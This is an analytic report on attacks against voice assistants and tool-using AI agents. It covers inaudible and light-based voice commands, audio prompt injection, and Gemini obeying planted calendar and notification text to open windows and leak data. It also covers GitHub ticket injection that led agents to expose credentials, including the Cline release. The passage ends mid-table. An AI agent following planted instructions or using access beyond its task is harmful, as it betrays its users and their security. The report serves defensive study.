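In the Federal Register's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), the FCC acknowledges that the new security measures are not sufficient to keep adversaries from originating false alerts. It proposes that stations reject any internet alert without a valid digital signature. Existing rules require stations to reject an alert with an invalid signature but let them transmit one with no signature. To sign an alert, the sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the text and encrypts it with a private key. The receiver uses the matching public key to confirm that the fingerprint came from the holder of the private key and matches the text.

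Requiring signatures seems to make internet alerts only slightly less available. More than 2,000 public authorities already use the federal system, which requires them. In a nationwide test in 2023, 23 of 20,682 participants, or about one in 900, reported a problem with the signature. However, a scheduled test can't show how well the checks would work during a disaster that had damaged the network.

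Signing alerts has much greater drawbacks on the broadcast route. The audio codes carry very little data, and an FCC advisory council calculated that one form of signature would add 8.6 seconds. Each station that relays an alert would have to sign it again, so an alert that passed through four stations could arrive more than half a minute late. Receivers would also need up-to-date certificates, the digital documents that link a public key to its owner. These typically last a year, and receivers renew them over the internet. A station that had lost its connection might be unable to obtain the sender's new certificate and so reject a genuine alert.

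Broadcasters value this route because it keeps working when the internet and mobile networks fail, and the FCC has declined to phase it out. The FCC has asked whether only certain organisations in each state should be able to sign broadcast alerts, which would leave fewer keys to manage. It has also asked whether an attacker could still alter or replay the spoken part of an alert whose codes carried a valid signature.

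## What happened when voice assistants obeyed any voice?

A smart speaker lets anyone who can make a sound in a stranger's home operate the stranger's equipment, whereas a false emergency alert passes through equipment that belongs to broadcasters. In 2017, American television broadcasts triggered viewers' smart speakers, first by accident and later on purpose.

### Television and the smart speaker

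In January 2017, a morning programme in San Diego covered a six-year-old girl in Texas who had talked to her parents' Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs the assistant Alexa. A $160 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies were then delivered to the house. The presenter Jim Patton said he loved the girl saying "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), Echo devices in viewers' homes then tried to order dollhouses too. Patton was only commenting on the story, although the headline presents his words as an order. Fortune (2017) went further, describing an "inadvertent shopping spree".

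Both reports relied on local accounts, and nobody seems to have found a viewer who received a dollhouse. The fact-checking site Snopes looked for such orders a month later and could not confirm any. Amazon said that buying by voice required a request and then a spoken "yes" when Alexa asked for confirmation. Snopes tried to place orders on two devices, and Alexa asked for confirmation every time. A source told Adweek there was no influx of dollhouse orders after the programme. Amazon doubted even the original story, because the girl would have had to request and confirm two separate items by mistake.

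Amazon had an interest in saying this, and it could have changed the software before Snopes ran its tests. Still, the most the evidence supports is that the programme probably woke some devices and a few may have started to place an order. No purchase has been confirmed. If devices did wake, the wake word failed to keep the broadcast out, but requiring a spoken "yes" to complete an order worked, because Patton never said it.

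Google's Super Bowl advertisement for its Home speaker set off devices, seemingly by accident (Price, 2017, *Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*). In April 2017, Burger King did this deliberately with a 15-second advertisement in which an actor asked Google's assistant what the Whopper burger was. Google Home speakers near a television answered by reading from the Whopper's Wikipedia page. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that the advertisement stopped working after about three hours. The speakers still lit up when they heard it but did not answer, although they would answer a person who asked about the Whopper. Google had apparently blocked that recording.

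Burger King aired new versions the same night. Commercial Archive counted at least three with a different voice, one of them a woman's, and the company said they had all triggered the speakers. Google's block was narrow enough to leave ordinary questions alone, but that also made it easy to get around. It recognised a recording but could not tell a television from a person. A block on known messages also can't be put in place until someone has noticed the first one. That delay does little harm when the result is an unwanted advertisement, but the block would come too late if the message unlocked a front door.

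The advertiser controlled only the question. The answer came from a Wikipedia page that anyone could edit, so one stranger could make the device talk while another decided what it would say. People soon edited the page, and Price mentions a version that listed a "medium-sized child" among the ingredients.

Amazon automated the blocking of recordings. It fingerprinted the audio of its own 2018 Super Bowl advertisement in advance so that Alexa would ignore it. Fortune (2018) reports that for unexpected broadcasts, Amazon's servers could detect matching audio and create a fingerprint on the spot, which by Amazon's own estimate stopped 80 to 90% of devices from responding. At that rate, a programme that woke a million devices would still get a response from 100,000 to 200,000 of them. The method also can't block a new command played in a single home, because there is no matching audio to compare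 it with.

### Commands that nobody in the room had spoken

Voice assistants acted on words that reached the microphone as if someone nearby had said them. Owners could at least hear the actor in Burger King's ad, so they could tell what had happened. Laboratory studies later showed that a device could accept a command when nobody present had spoken.

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) got 16 device models, which used seven speech recognition systems between them, to accept commands that people cannot hear. The devices' microphones turned ultrasound into a signal that the software recognised as speech. The researchers used these commands to start a video call on an iPhone and change the navigation in an Audi, among other things. Each attack worked on at least one recognition system, but not necessarily on all seven.

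Light Commands, a study by Sugawara and colleagues, showed that commands can be sent to voice assistants without sound, because microphones also respond to light. The researchers used light to send commands to smart speakers up to 110 metres away, the longest distance they could safely test. In another test, they reached a device from a tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window that might have kept out a stranger's voice. The devices acted on a signal that reached only one of their several microphones, although a real voice would have reached them all.

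Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, found that an Echo would carry out commands in audio it was playing itself. To play the audio, an attacker had to connect a phone while briefly near the device or get a user to open a malicious radio app. By also exploiting a second flaw they had discovered, the researchers succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts to control lights, 11 of 15 phone calls, 8 of 9 calendar changes and all five purchases, though one was of the wrong product. They say the method could also unlock a front door, but lights were the only household equipment they tested.

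None of these studies reports a criminal case. The researchers attacked their own devices and accounts. A burglar would often find it hard to arrange the same conditions, and many would find it easier to break a window. Attacks using light need a clear line of sight and careful aim. The early inaudible attacks worked from less than two metres away, according to Sugawara and colleagues. When Esposito and colleagues tried their method in three households, everyone in the same room as the Echo heard the commands.

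However, the lack of reported crimes is only weak evidence that there have been none. A device that accepts a false command handles it like a real one, so a victim might find an unlocked door and assume that someone in the family had forgotten to lock it. The studies show what these devices accepted in tests, but it is unknown how often anyone has used the methods outside a laboratory.

### Why did the checks let these commands through?

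Voice assistants did have some checks. Most were meant to prevent mistakes or identify whose account to use, and they did that reasonably well, but they failed when a stranger deliberately sent a command.

#### Unknown voices could open doors but not buy things

Some smart speakers can learn the voices of the people in a household. Sugawara and colleagues found that Google Home and Alexa devices blocked purchases by unrecognised voices but let them unlock doors. This seems backwards, because a burglary is harder to undo than an unwanted purchase.

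This was probably because voice recognition on these devices was a convenience. It let the assistant give each family member the right personal content and treated unknown voices as guests. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the devices refused purchases from guests because they could not identify which account to charge. Unlocking a door involves no charge, so this problem did not arise. In the terms used for Ines's house, the device had some evidence about who was speaking but did not use it to decide whether that person was authorised to open the door.

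Even the protection for purchases depended on the settings. Voice recognition was off by default on smart speakers, and a device that has not learned any voices cannot reject a stranger's. This may be why Esposito and colleagues completed all five of their purchases with a synthetic voice. They note that users could train Alexa to recognise their voices, but that Amazon did not use this to restrict actions because researchers already knew of ways to fool such systems.

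#### Phones checked the wake word but not the command

A phone usually has one owner, so it can be stricter about whose voice it obeys. The phones that Sugawara and colleagues tested had voice recognition on by default and were supposed to respond only to their owner. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system like Apple's Siri first compares the wake phrase with samples of the owner's voice. Once activated, it typically passes the command to software designed to work with any voice.

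Neither phase checks who spoke the command, though each makes sense separately. The first keeps one person talking to Siri from waking every iPhone in an office. The second identifies the words, and it needs to work for all accents and voices.

Sugawara and colleagues trained Android and Apple phones on a woman's voice. The phones then carried out commands in a man's voice, as long as the wake phrase was in the woman's voice. An impostor would therefore need to copy only a short phrase that the owner often says aloud. The voice matching was also imprecise. For each of the four phones and tablets in the study, the researchers found a voice that passed as the owner's among only 18 ready-made synthetic voices.

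This is like checking the signature on an envelope and then acting on whatever letter is inside.

#### Some PINs allowed unlimited guesses

A spoken PIN is meant to stop a stranger who can talk to the device but does not know the secret. It protects the door only if the stranger gets very few guesses. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts and then required the user to use the phone app. Google's assistant left PIN checks to the lock and car makers, and some of them set no limit on attempts.

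Sugawara and colleagues tested a popular smart lock made by August. It accepted PINs as short as one digit and allowed unlimited wrong guesses with no wait between them. The researchers had a computer read out PINs in a synthetic voice, at about 13 seconds per attempt. Trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs at that speed takes 36 hours, and the door opened when the computer reached the right one.

Three guesses at a randomly chosen four-digit PIN have a 0.03% chance of success. Unlimited guesses are certain to succeed if nobody interrupts, and a family might easily be away for a weekend. Almost all of the PIN's protection therefore comes from the limit on attempts. Ford's cars had the same weakness when owners connected them to Google's assistant.

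Limiting guesses doesn't help if someone overhears the PIN. Owners have to say it aloud, they often use the same one for several products, and one PIN may cover several commands in the same app. Protecting more commands with a PIN therefore gives an eavesdropper more chances to hear it, as Sugawara and colleagues point out.

A stranger may also choose a command that needs no PIN. The August lock required one, but voice-controlled garage door openers often did not. If a door connects the garage to the kitchen, the front door lock then provides little protection. An unofficial app for Tesla cars let the researchers unlock the doors and the trunk by voice without a PIN. Each manufacturer or app developer had decided separately which commands were dangerous, and no one was responsible for the household as a whole.

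#### The "yes" could come from the attacker

Amazon's request for confirmation gives someone a chance to say no if Alexa mishears a conversation or a child asks for a dollhouse. It also works when the command comes from a television presenter, who doesn't answer the question.

Confirmation questions worked much less well against Esposito and colleagues, who knew they were coming. The Echo asked for confirmation before every phone call and some other actions, so the researchers included a "yes" in the audio. Because the "yes" came from the same source as the command, it was no further evidence that a person in the room wanted the action.

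Some checks in the Light Commands study did stop attacks. Sugawara and colleagues could unlock a Tesla by voice but could not start it without the key nearby. They could start a Ford's engine, but it stopped as soon as they shifted out of "Park". On phones, the Siri and Alexa apps asked the user to unlock the screen before opening a front door or turning off an alarm. None of these checks relied on sound, so a stranger who could produce any sound still could not have passed them.

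### What do assistants require now?

Alexa, at least, now has stricter rules for unlocking doors. According to Consumer Reports, voice unlocking is off by default, and to turn it on the owner must enter the Amazon account's email address and password and set a PIN. The user must then say the PIN every time, and Alexa disables the feature after three failures. According to eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R10 with Alexa*, unlocking requires a four-digit PIN with Alexa and a spoken code with Google's assistant. Schlage says that "most" smart home systems require a PIN for unlocking by voice, so owners of other systems still need to check.

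Amazon has more detailed rules for cars. Its *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, last updated in July 2026, gives developers two ways to let people unlock a car through Alexa. In the first, Alexa must recognise the user's voice with sufficient confidence, and the user must also give a personal PIN or a one-time password. In the second, the user gives a PIN that the car's manufacturer manages. This PIN must have at least four digits, and after three wrong attempts in a row, even the correct PIN must stop working until the owner resets it.

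These rules address very short PINs and unlimited guesses, two of the failures that Sugawara and colleagues found. The limit on guesses has a small drawback, since anyone the assistant can hear can disable voice unlocking by saying three wrong PINs. The owner would then have to reset the PIN but could still use the key.

One-time passwords also help against eavesdropping, because someone who overhears one can't reuse it as they could an ordinary PIN. The owner has to register a mobile number to use them, presumably because the password arrives by phone. If so, a stranger outside the window would need the owner's phone as well as a way to send the command.

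Amazon does not let a recognised voice alone unlock a car, which seems sensible given how easily synthetic voices passed as the owner's in the phone tests. Voice recognition also poses a privacy risk. Price warns that it gives companies another way to identify people, and notes that US federal and state laws treat voice prints as biometric data that needs protection.

For shopping, Amazon described a lighter check in 2017. The buyer says "yes", and a household can add a confirmation code or turn off voice purchasing. This is reasonable for items that the buyer can return free of charge, but it leaves the default setting open to the kind of attack that Esposito and colleagues carried out.

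The researchers reported their findings to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated the problem as medium severity. As of that November, it had not fixed any of the three flaws but aimed to do so in December. The researchers' main suggestion was that the Echo should ignore wake words in its own output. This fix would be narrow but useful, because a device can check the audio it is playing even if it cannot identify who is in the room.

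### Audio models that can use tools

The assistants in these studies turned speech into text and matched it to a fixed set of actions. Some newer language models process sound directly, and developers have given some of them tools for sending email or searching the web. This creates a problem that even perfect voice recognition would not solve.

Suppose Ines asks such a model to summarise a recording of a meeting. The request is in her voice, she is in the room, and she is allowed to use the assistant. But the recording is also audio input, and someone else made it. If the recording contains a hidden instruction, the model may follow it as if Ines had given it. This is indirect prompt injection through audio, similar to planting text in a calendar invitation that Google's Gemini will read.

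Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on 13 large audio-language models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They altered recordings so that the changes sounded like natural echo to a listener but made the model do something the attacker had chosen. The attacker did not know what the user would ask. For each target, the researchers prepared a recording using one set of user requests and tested it with 100 different ones.

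Three of the models could use tools. On average, the altered recordings got them to run an unwanted web search in up to 96% of tests. The average was 79% for a harder task, in which the model had to look up the user's calendar and then email the entries to someone. Voxtral-Mini did this in only 59% of tests, mainly because it often asked the user before sending the email.

To make these recordings, an attacker needs the model's internal parameters, which many developers publish. Chen and colleagues also made recordings with published models and tested the recordings on three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI, causing unwanted tool use in 41 to 65% of tests. They chose only recordings that had already worked on the published models, so an attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less often. They also sent the audio to the agents as data over the internet instead of playing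 it in a room.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied attacks in which someone with no access to the model plays a disguised command while the user is talking. They tested 11 models with simulated tools, so no real payment or message went out. On average, the models followed the attacker's command in 49% of tests. The rate ranged from about 6% to 82%, depending on the disguise.

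| Test | What the attacker had | Unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: three models run locally | The model's parameters | 79% to 96% on average, depending on the task |
| Chen and colleagues: three commercial agents | The parameters of a related model, and recordings that had worked on it | 41%, 58% and 65% |
| Liu and colleagues: 11 models with simulated tools | No access to the model | 27% to 69%, with an average of 49% |

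The highest rate in Liu and colleagues' study was 69%, for a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the lowest was 27%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google has since released newer models. Flash-Lite was not necessarily safer, because with no attack it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. It may have missed many of the attacker's commands for the same reason it missed the user's.

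Liu and colleagues see a paradox in which models that hear better are also easier to attack, but their own results suggest that the link is fairly loose. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, handled ordinary requests as well as Gemini 3 Pro but followed the attacker less often, in 45% of tests.

These percentages also depend partly on another language model's judgments of whether each attack succeeded, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may be biased. They warn that a tool call in the simulation does not prove that a real product would carry out the same action.

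The researchers tested one real product, a phone with the Chinese assistant Doubao. They played hidden commands while twenty volunteers from their laboratory used the phone. Inaudible commands made it do what the attacker wanted in about 60% of trials, and few volunteers noticed anything. In a separate demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker. These results are stronger evidence than a simulation, but they come from a laboratory, with one device and a small group of people. Neither of the 2026 studies reports that criminals have used these methods.

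#### Can software detect a hidden command?

Chen and colleagues added examples of hidden instructions to the model's prompt as a warning, but for most kinds of attack the success rate fell by only a little, less than seven percentage points.

Liu and colleagues had better results with a check that runs before the audio reaches the model. Their software separates overlapping sounds, compares the voices, and blocks the request if a voice other than the user's is saying something meaningful. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, so it also works for guests. Across the ten kinds of attack, it reduced the average success rate from 49% to about 14%.

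The check can miss some attacks because it looks for a second person. Liu and colleagues say it is less reliable if the attacker plays back the user's own voice or a good imitation of it. It would probably also miss the altered recordings that Chen and colleagues made, which need not contain a second voice.

It can also misclassify innocent conversation as an attack. It wrongly blocked no more than 1% of ordinary requests against the background noise of a street or a bus, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm the request in such cases, which would interrupt about one in three genuine requests in a meeting.

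## How has third-party text reached the actions of AI agents?

An agent that reads email, a calendar or a public forum takes in text from anyone who can write there, so written instructions can reach it more easily than a spoken command can reach a smart speaker's microphone. Researchers have planted text this way to operate household equipment through Google's assistant and to extract credentials from coding agents. In February 2026, the same method probably helped an intruder publish an unauthorised version of a popular programming tool.

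### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini-based assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They needed only the victim's email address to send an email or calendar invitation, or share a document, that contained instructions for the assistant. Nothing happened until the victim asked an ordinary question, such as what was on the calendar that week. The assistant then fetched the invitation along with the real appointments, which put the attackers' instructions in the same context as the victim's question.

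In one demonstration, text in a calendar invitation caused an assistant to open the windows of the user's apartment after the user asked about upcoming events and thanked it for the answer. Other invitations caused it to turn on the boiler and the lights.

Google had already built in some separation between agents. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each task and passes parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email, the home and so on. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent keeps its working context to itself. But each agent reports its results to the orchestrator, and the calendar agent's results included the text of the stranger's invitation. That text therefore reached the one component that could start all the other agents, so the attack worked even though the calendar agent had no authority over the windows.

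Nassi and colleagues sorted 14 scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each one:

| Class | Scenarios, with the risk before any new defences |
|---|---|
| Changing the assistant's answers in one conversation | Abusive content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Planting text in its long-term memory | Disinformation (low) |
| Misusing the tool that fetched the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
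| Starting a different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Opening other apps on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking emails (critical), a worm that emails itself to the victim's contacts (critical) |

The last class affected only Android phones. The evidence is also weaker for three of the scenarios. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration. They inferred that phishing was possible because they had made the assistant show a link of their choice, and that a worm was possible because they had extracted email data.

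An invitation also has to appear in the victim's calendar. Google lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they reply by email. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. They add that a stricter setting would not stop a spouse, a boss or a former friend, who may have the strongest reasons to find out where the victim is or to get into the victim's apartment.

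### How the researchers scored the risk

The ratings come from a method that Nassi and colleagues adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. It combines a likelihood score with an impact score. Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each rated from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. For the windows, the factors were:

| Factor | Before new defences | With new defences |
|---|---|---|
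| Equipment | 3: a laptop or phone | 1: a cluster of AI chips |
| Expertise | 2: a computing graduate | 1: a specialist with a doctorate |
| Window of opportunity | 3: any time | 3: any time |
| Knowledge needed | 2: the victim's email address | 0: how the defences work inside |
| Preparation | 3: less than a day | 0: several months |
| What the victim must do | 2: make a common request | 2: make a common request |
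| Mean | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The calculation for the first column is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A mean of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Impact is the worst of four ratings. Opening the windows has a negligible financial effect and a minor operational one, because the owner can easily close them again. The safety rating is severe, since a burglar could climb in, and the privacy rating is critical, since someone could photograph the residents. The overall impact is therefore critical, and a very likely attack with a critical impact has a critical risk.

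The second column shows the scores if Google adopts five defences that Nassi and colleagues recommend, including stricter isolation between agents and a check on whether outside text has changed what the assistant is about to do. The mean falls to 1.17, just below the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", and the risk drops to medium. If an attacker needed a few weeks of preparation instead of several months, the score for that factor would rise from 0 to 1, the mean would rise to 1.33, and the risk would be high again.

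Nassi and colleagues state that 73% of the threats were high to critical before the new defences, although their list has 10 out of 14, or 71%. With the defences, they rated six threats medium, four low and four very low. These later ratings are estimates, because the researchers did not repeat the attacks against a system with all five defences.

"Likelihood" here means how easy an attack is, and an easy attack may still be rare if few people want to carry it out. Because the score is a mean of six factors, it can also be high when one factor makes the attack hard. An attack that required inside knowledge of Google's software would score 0 for knowledge, but if it scored 3 for everything else, its mean would still be 2.5, which counts as very likely. The scores are more useful for deciding which attacks to deal with first than for predicting how many people will be attacked.

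### What did Google fix?

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In a statement that June, Google described three main changes. The assistant now asks the user to confirm more of the risky actions, including those that control devices or cross from one app to another. It also handles links more strictly and uses improved classifiers, which are programs that detect malicious instructions in text. Google's staff reran the original attacks with many variations and concluded that the defences worked.

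The researchers made a product that people were already using open real windows, so Google's description of the scenarios in its statement as "theoretical" understates them. For safety, the researchers did this only in their own accounts and homes. They reported demonstrations without success rates. A video of the windows opening proves that an invitation could do it, but doesn't show how many attempts failed first or how often the same invitation would work on a stranger's account. The assistants ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced.

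### Phone notifications as another way in

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, later tested the repaired assistant. According to its *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), the earlier method for operating the windows failed in every attempt, but a new method using text that arrived in phone notifications succeeded.

Gemini's voice assistant can read new messages aloud, which means it processes whatever the senders wrote. Anyone who can make a notification appear on the phone, through SMS, WhatsApp, Slack or another app, can therefore give the assistant text. People mostly use this feature when they can't hold the phone, such as while driving, so they are unlikely to see anything odd that appears on the screen.

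SafeBreach's researchers opened windows and made a phone stream video through Zoom, although they had specially configured the test phone for the video. They also produced effects that the calendar study had not. The assistant announced a false message as if it came from a real contact of the user. It stored a false name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Stored information and scheduled tasks outlast the conversation. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a message to their phone could also affect the assistant on their computer or smart speaker.

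Google's new confirmation step did not prevent this, because the assistant treated an ordinary reply from the user as consent to an action the user knew nothing about.

SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that an improved classifier now stopped these attacks. SafeBreach published its findings in June 2026. The classifier may well stop these messages and others like them, but the assistant still processes its instructions and strangers' text together, and SafeBreach argues that an attacker only has to write something that looks legitimate enough to pass. Writing for Google's security team, Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

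SafeBreach's work also casts some doubt on the "unlikely" rating in the earlier study. Nassi and colleagues expected that an attacker would need months and a cluster of AI chips to get past good defences. SafeBreach got past Google's defences by trial and error and reported it less than two months after Google's statement. This is not a direct test of the estimate, because Google's defences were not the same five that Nassi and colleagues assumed, and SafeBreach already knew the product unusually well.

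An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent's access without using text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) described a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, because the software never checked that a person had clicked. The fake click could start only one of nine built-in tasks, whereas someone who plants text can ask for anything the agent's tools allow.

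### Public tickets that start a coding agent

The owner of a Gemini assistant had to ask it something before the stranger's text could take effect. Some software projects have removed that step. Many developers keep their code on the website GitHub, where anyone with an account can usually open an "issue" on a public project to report a bug or request a feature. Popular projects receive many issues, and some maintainers sort them with an AI agent that runs in the project's build system, the automated service that tests code and publishes new versions. A new issue starts the agent, so the stranger decides both when it runs and what it reads.

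Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 report from the security company Aikido, describes projects that put the text of tickets straight into an AI agent's prompt and gave the agent powerful credentials and tools for running commands or editing tickets. Any GitHub user could trigger some of these agents, while only a collaborator could trigger others.

Google's own Gemini CLI, a coding tool, was one of the affected projects. Its ticket-sorting agent held a Google Cloud token, a key for the Gemini service and a GitHub token that could edit both tickets and proposed code changes. Aikido tested a private copy of the project with dummy credentials. The agent responded to text in a ticket by writing credentials into that ticket, where anyone could have read them if the project had been public. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report.

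Daelman says that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. That figure counts vulnerable setups, not break-ins, and only some of the setups were confirmed to be exploitable. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that Aikido withheld some of its evidence while it worked with the companies on fixes, so outsiders could not check the number. Aikido also sells software that scans for this problem. The Gemini CLI case is the strongest part of Aikido's report because Google accepted the finding and changed the project.

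By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for GitHub ran only when the person who triggered them had permission to change the project. This authorization check would have stopped a stranger's ticket from starting the agent. But it made the agent nearly useless for sorting tickets from the public, so maintainers had a practical reason to turn it off. Daelman calls the setting that disables the check in Anthropic's agent "extremely dangerous". In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger an agent with that setting could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token.

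### The Cline release

Cline, a coding assistant with about five million installs, had turned that default off. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that on 21 December 2025 the company added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the tickets on its GitHub project. Any GitHub user could open a ticket, and the agent could run commands on the build machine while handling it.

The developers had limited the agent to reading the project's code and editing tickets on GitHub. However, the build system let the agent's job share stored files with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night and held the credentials for doing so. Someone who controlled the agent could use the shared files to get those credentials, which could also be used to publish official versions. A ticket written by anyone could therefore indirectly affect software on millions of developers' computers.

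The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. According to his account, *Clinejection*, he sent further emails and messaged Cline's chief executive but got no useful reply. He made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Cline also began replacing its credentials, but its staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line version of Cline, and left the exposed one working. The replacement seemed complete because npm's management page showed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had valid Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all its old credentials.

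Early on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a new version of the command-line tool. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this version secretly installed OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, on the developer's machine. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites a count by the company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Automated systems may have made some of these downloads, so the number of people affected could be lower. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations the same day.

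The official notice, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident's severity as "low". OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the intruder changed nothing else in the package. But the outcome was mild only because of what the intruder chose to install, and the same token could have been used to deliver malware to the same machines. OpenClaw is also itself an agent that can act on messages, and it was installed on computers whose owners had not asked for it.

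The intruder probably got the token by planting text in a ticket. Khan saw signs that somebody had tampered with the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. He calls the ticket-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says the actual route is unclear. His tests on a copy of the project showed that the agent would follow instructions in a ticket. The unauthorised release certainly happened, so this is one of the few cases where planted text probably affected strangers' computers.

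Cline could have interrupted the attack with conventional measures, such as denying the ticket-sorting agent the ability to run arbitrary commands, which it did not need, or publishing test versions with credentials that could not publish the official one. Cline has since replaced the stored npm token with a method that verifies the build system's identity when it publishes. This removes the long-lived token that staff could overlook, but it would not stop an intruder who took control of the publishing job while it was running.

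### How common is planted text outside the laboratory?

Planted instructions are easiest to count on public web pages. In April 2026, Google published the results of searching Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the purpose of each match, and had people review the results. Most of the genuine examples were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI-generated answers, guidance for AI summaries, or requests that AI systems stay away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these were crude and looked like experiments by individual website owners.

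Google found 32% more text in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. The figure counts text that Google detected on pages, whether or not any agent read or obeyed it. Google did not give totals, so the increase may reflect a fairly small number of pages. It still suggests that interest is growing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own examples in the same week.

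Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases and then checked the matches, many of which were only articles or tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. These figures count planted instructions, whether or not an agent ever acted on them. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, which means they were written for machines.

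Not all of these instructions were attacks. In the Common Crawl data, website operators had placed 81% of them, and less than 2% came from visitors' comments. Thousands were meant to protect a site's content or detect automated visitors. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models on pages with planted text, and at most 8% of the attempts worked, even under the conditions that most favoured them.

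Legitimate companies may also try to get agents to do things their owners would refuse. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (December 2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud computing business had been sending prompts to AI agents to get data from users' machines and the agents' operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. Real agents are confirmed to have received these prompts, but there is no data on how many complied or what they sent back.

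Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but it does not show that the tools have worked on anyone.

None of these figures measures harm. The closest is the roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered Cline release, which shows how often the unwanted software was fetched but not how much damage it did. The web searches also cover only part of the problem, because they were limited to familiar wording on public pages. Neither search could have found an invitation like the one that opened the windows, because it goes to one person's private calendar.

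## What changes when text can move a robot or a vehicle?

The calendar attack on Gemini opened an apartment's windows, which could only open or close. A robot can perform the same basic action in thousands of places, and the place often determines whether anyone gets hurt. Even a genuine request from the owner can be dangerous if the robot carries it out in the wrong place.

### From a sentence to a movement

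A language-driven robot typically has two layers of control. In the top layer, a language model acts as the planner and picks from a library of skills, which are named functions for actions such as going to a place, grasping an object or landing. In the layer below, controllers turn each skill into motion. For example, the wheeled robot in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) has skills for driving to a region, mapping it and inspecting an object. When the planner calls the driving skill, ordinary software finds the shortest route and steers the wheels.

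Commercial systems have a similar structure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planning model that can call any function a developer defines. The planner leaves movement to a second model, which turns camera images and instructions into motion. In the previous generation, according to Google DeepMind (2025), the planner instructed the second model in natural language, so sentences also served as commands inside the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest of these motion models in November 2026.

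Limiting a robot to a list of skills prevents some harm, but a permitted skill can still be dangerous. "Go to the fire exit" combines a permitted skill with a valid location, but a robot that parks there during a fire blocks people's escape. Even a user with full authority over the robot may ask it to wait in the hall without knowing that someone is about to carry a pan of boiling water through the hall.

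Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration from Binghamton University in which a robot threw away a box with someone's medicine in it. Throwing away a box is allowed, so a check of that one call would find nothing wrong unless it also considered what was inside.

### Signs that a camera reads

A robot that uses a language model to process camera images also processes any text in view. A stranger can therefore give it input by putting up a sign, without access to the robot or its network. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. They prepared signs for each task and counted how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

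| Task | Kind of test | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
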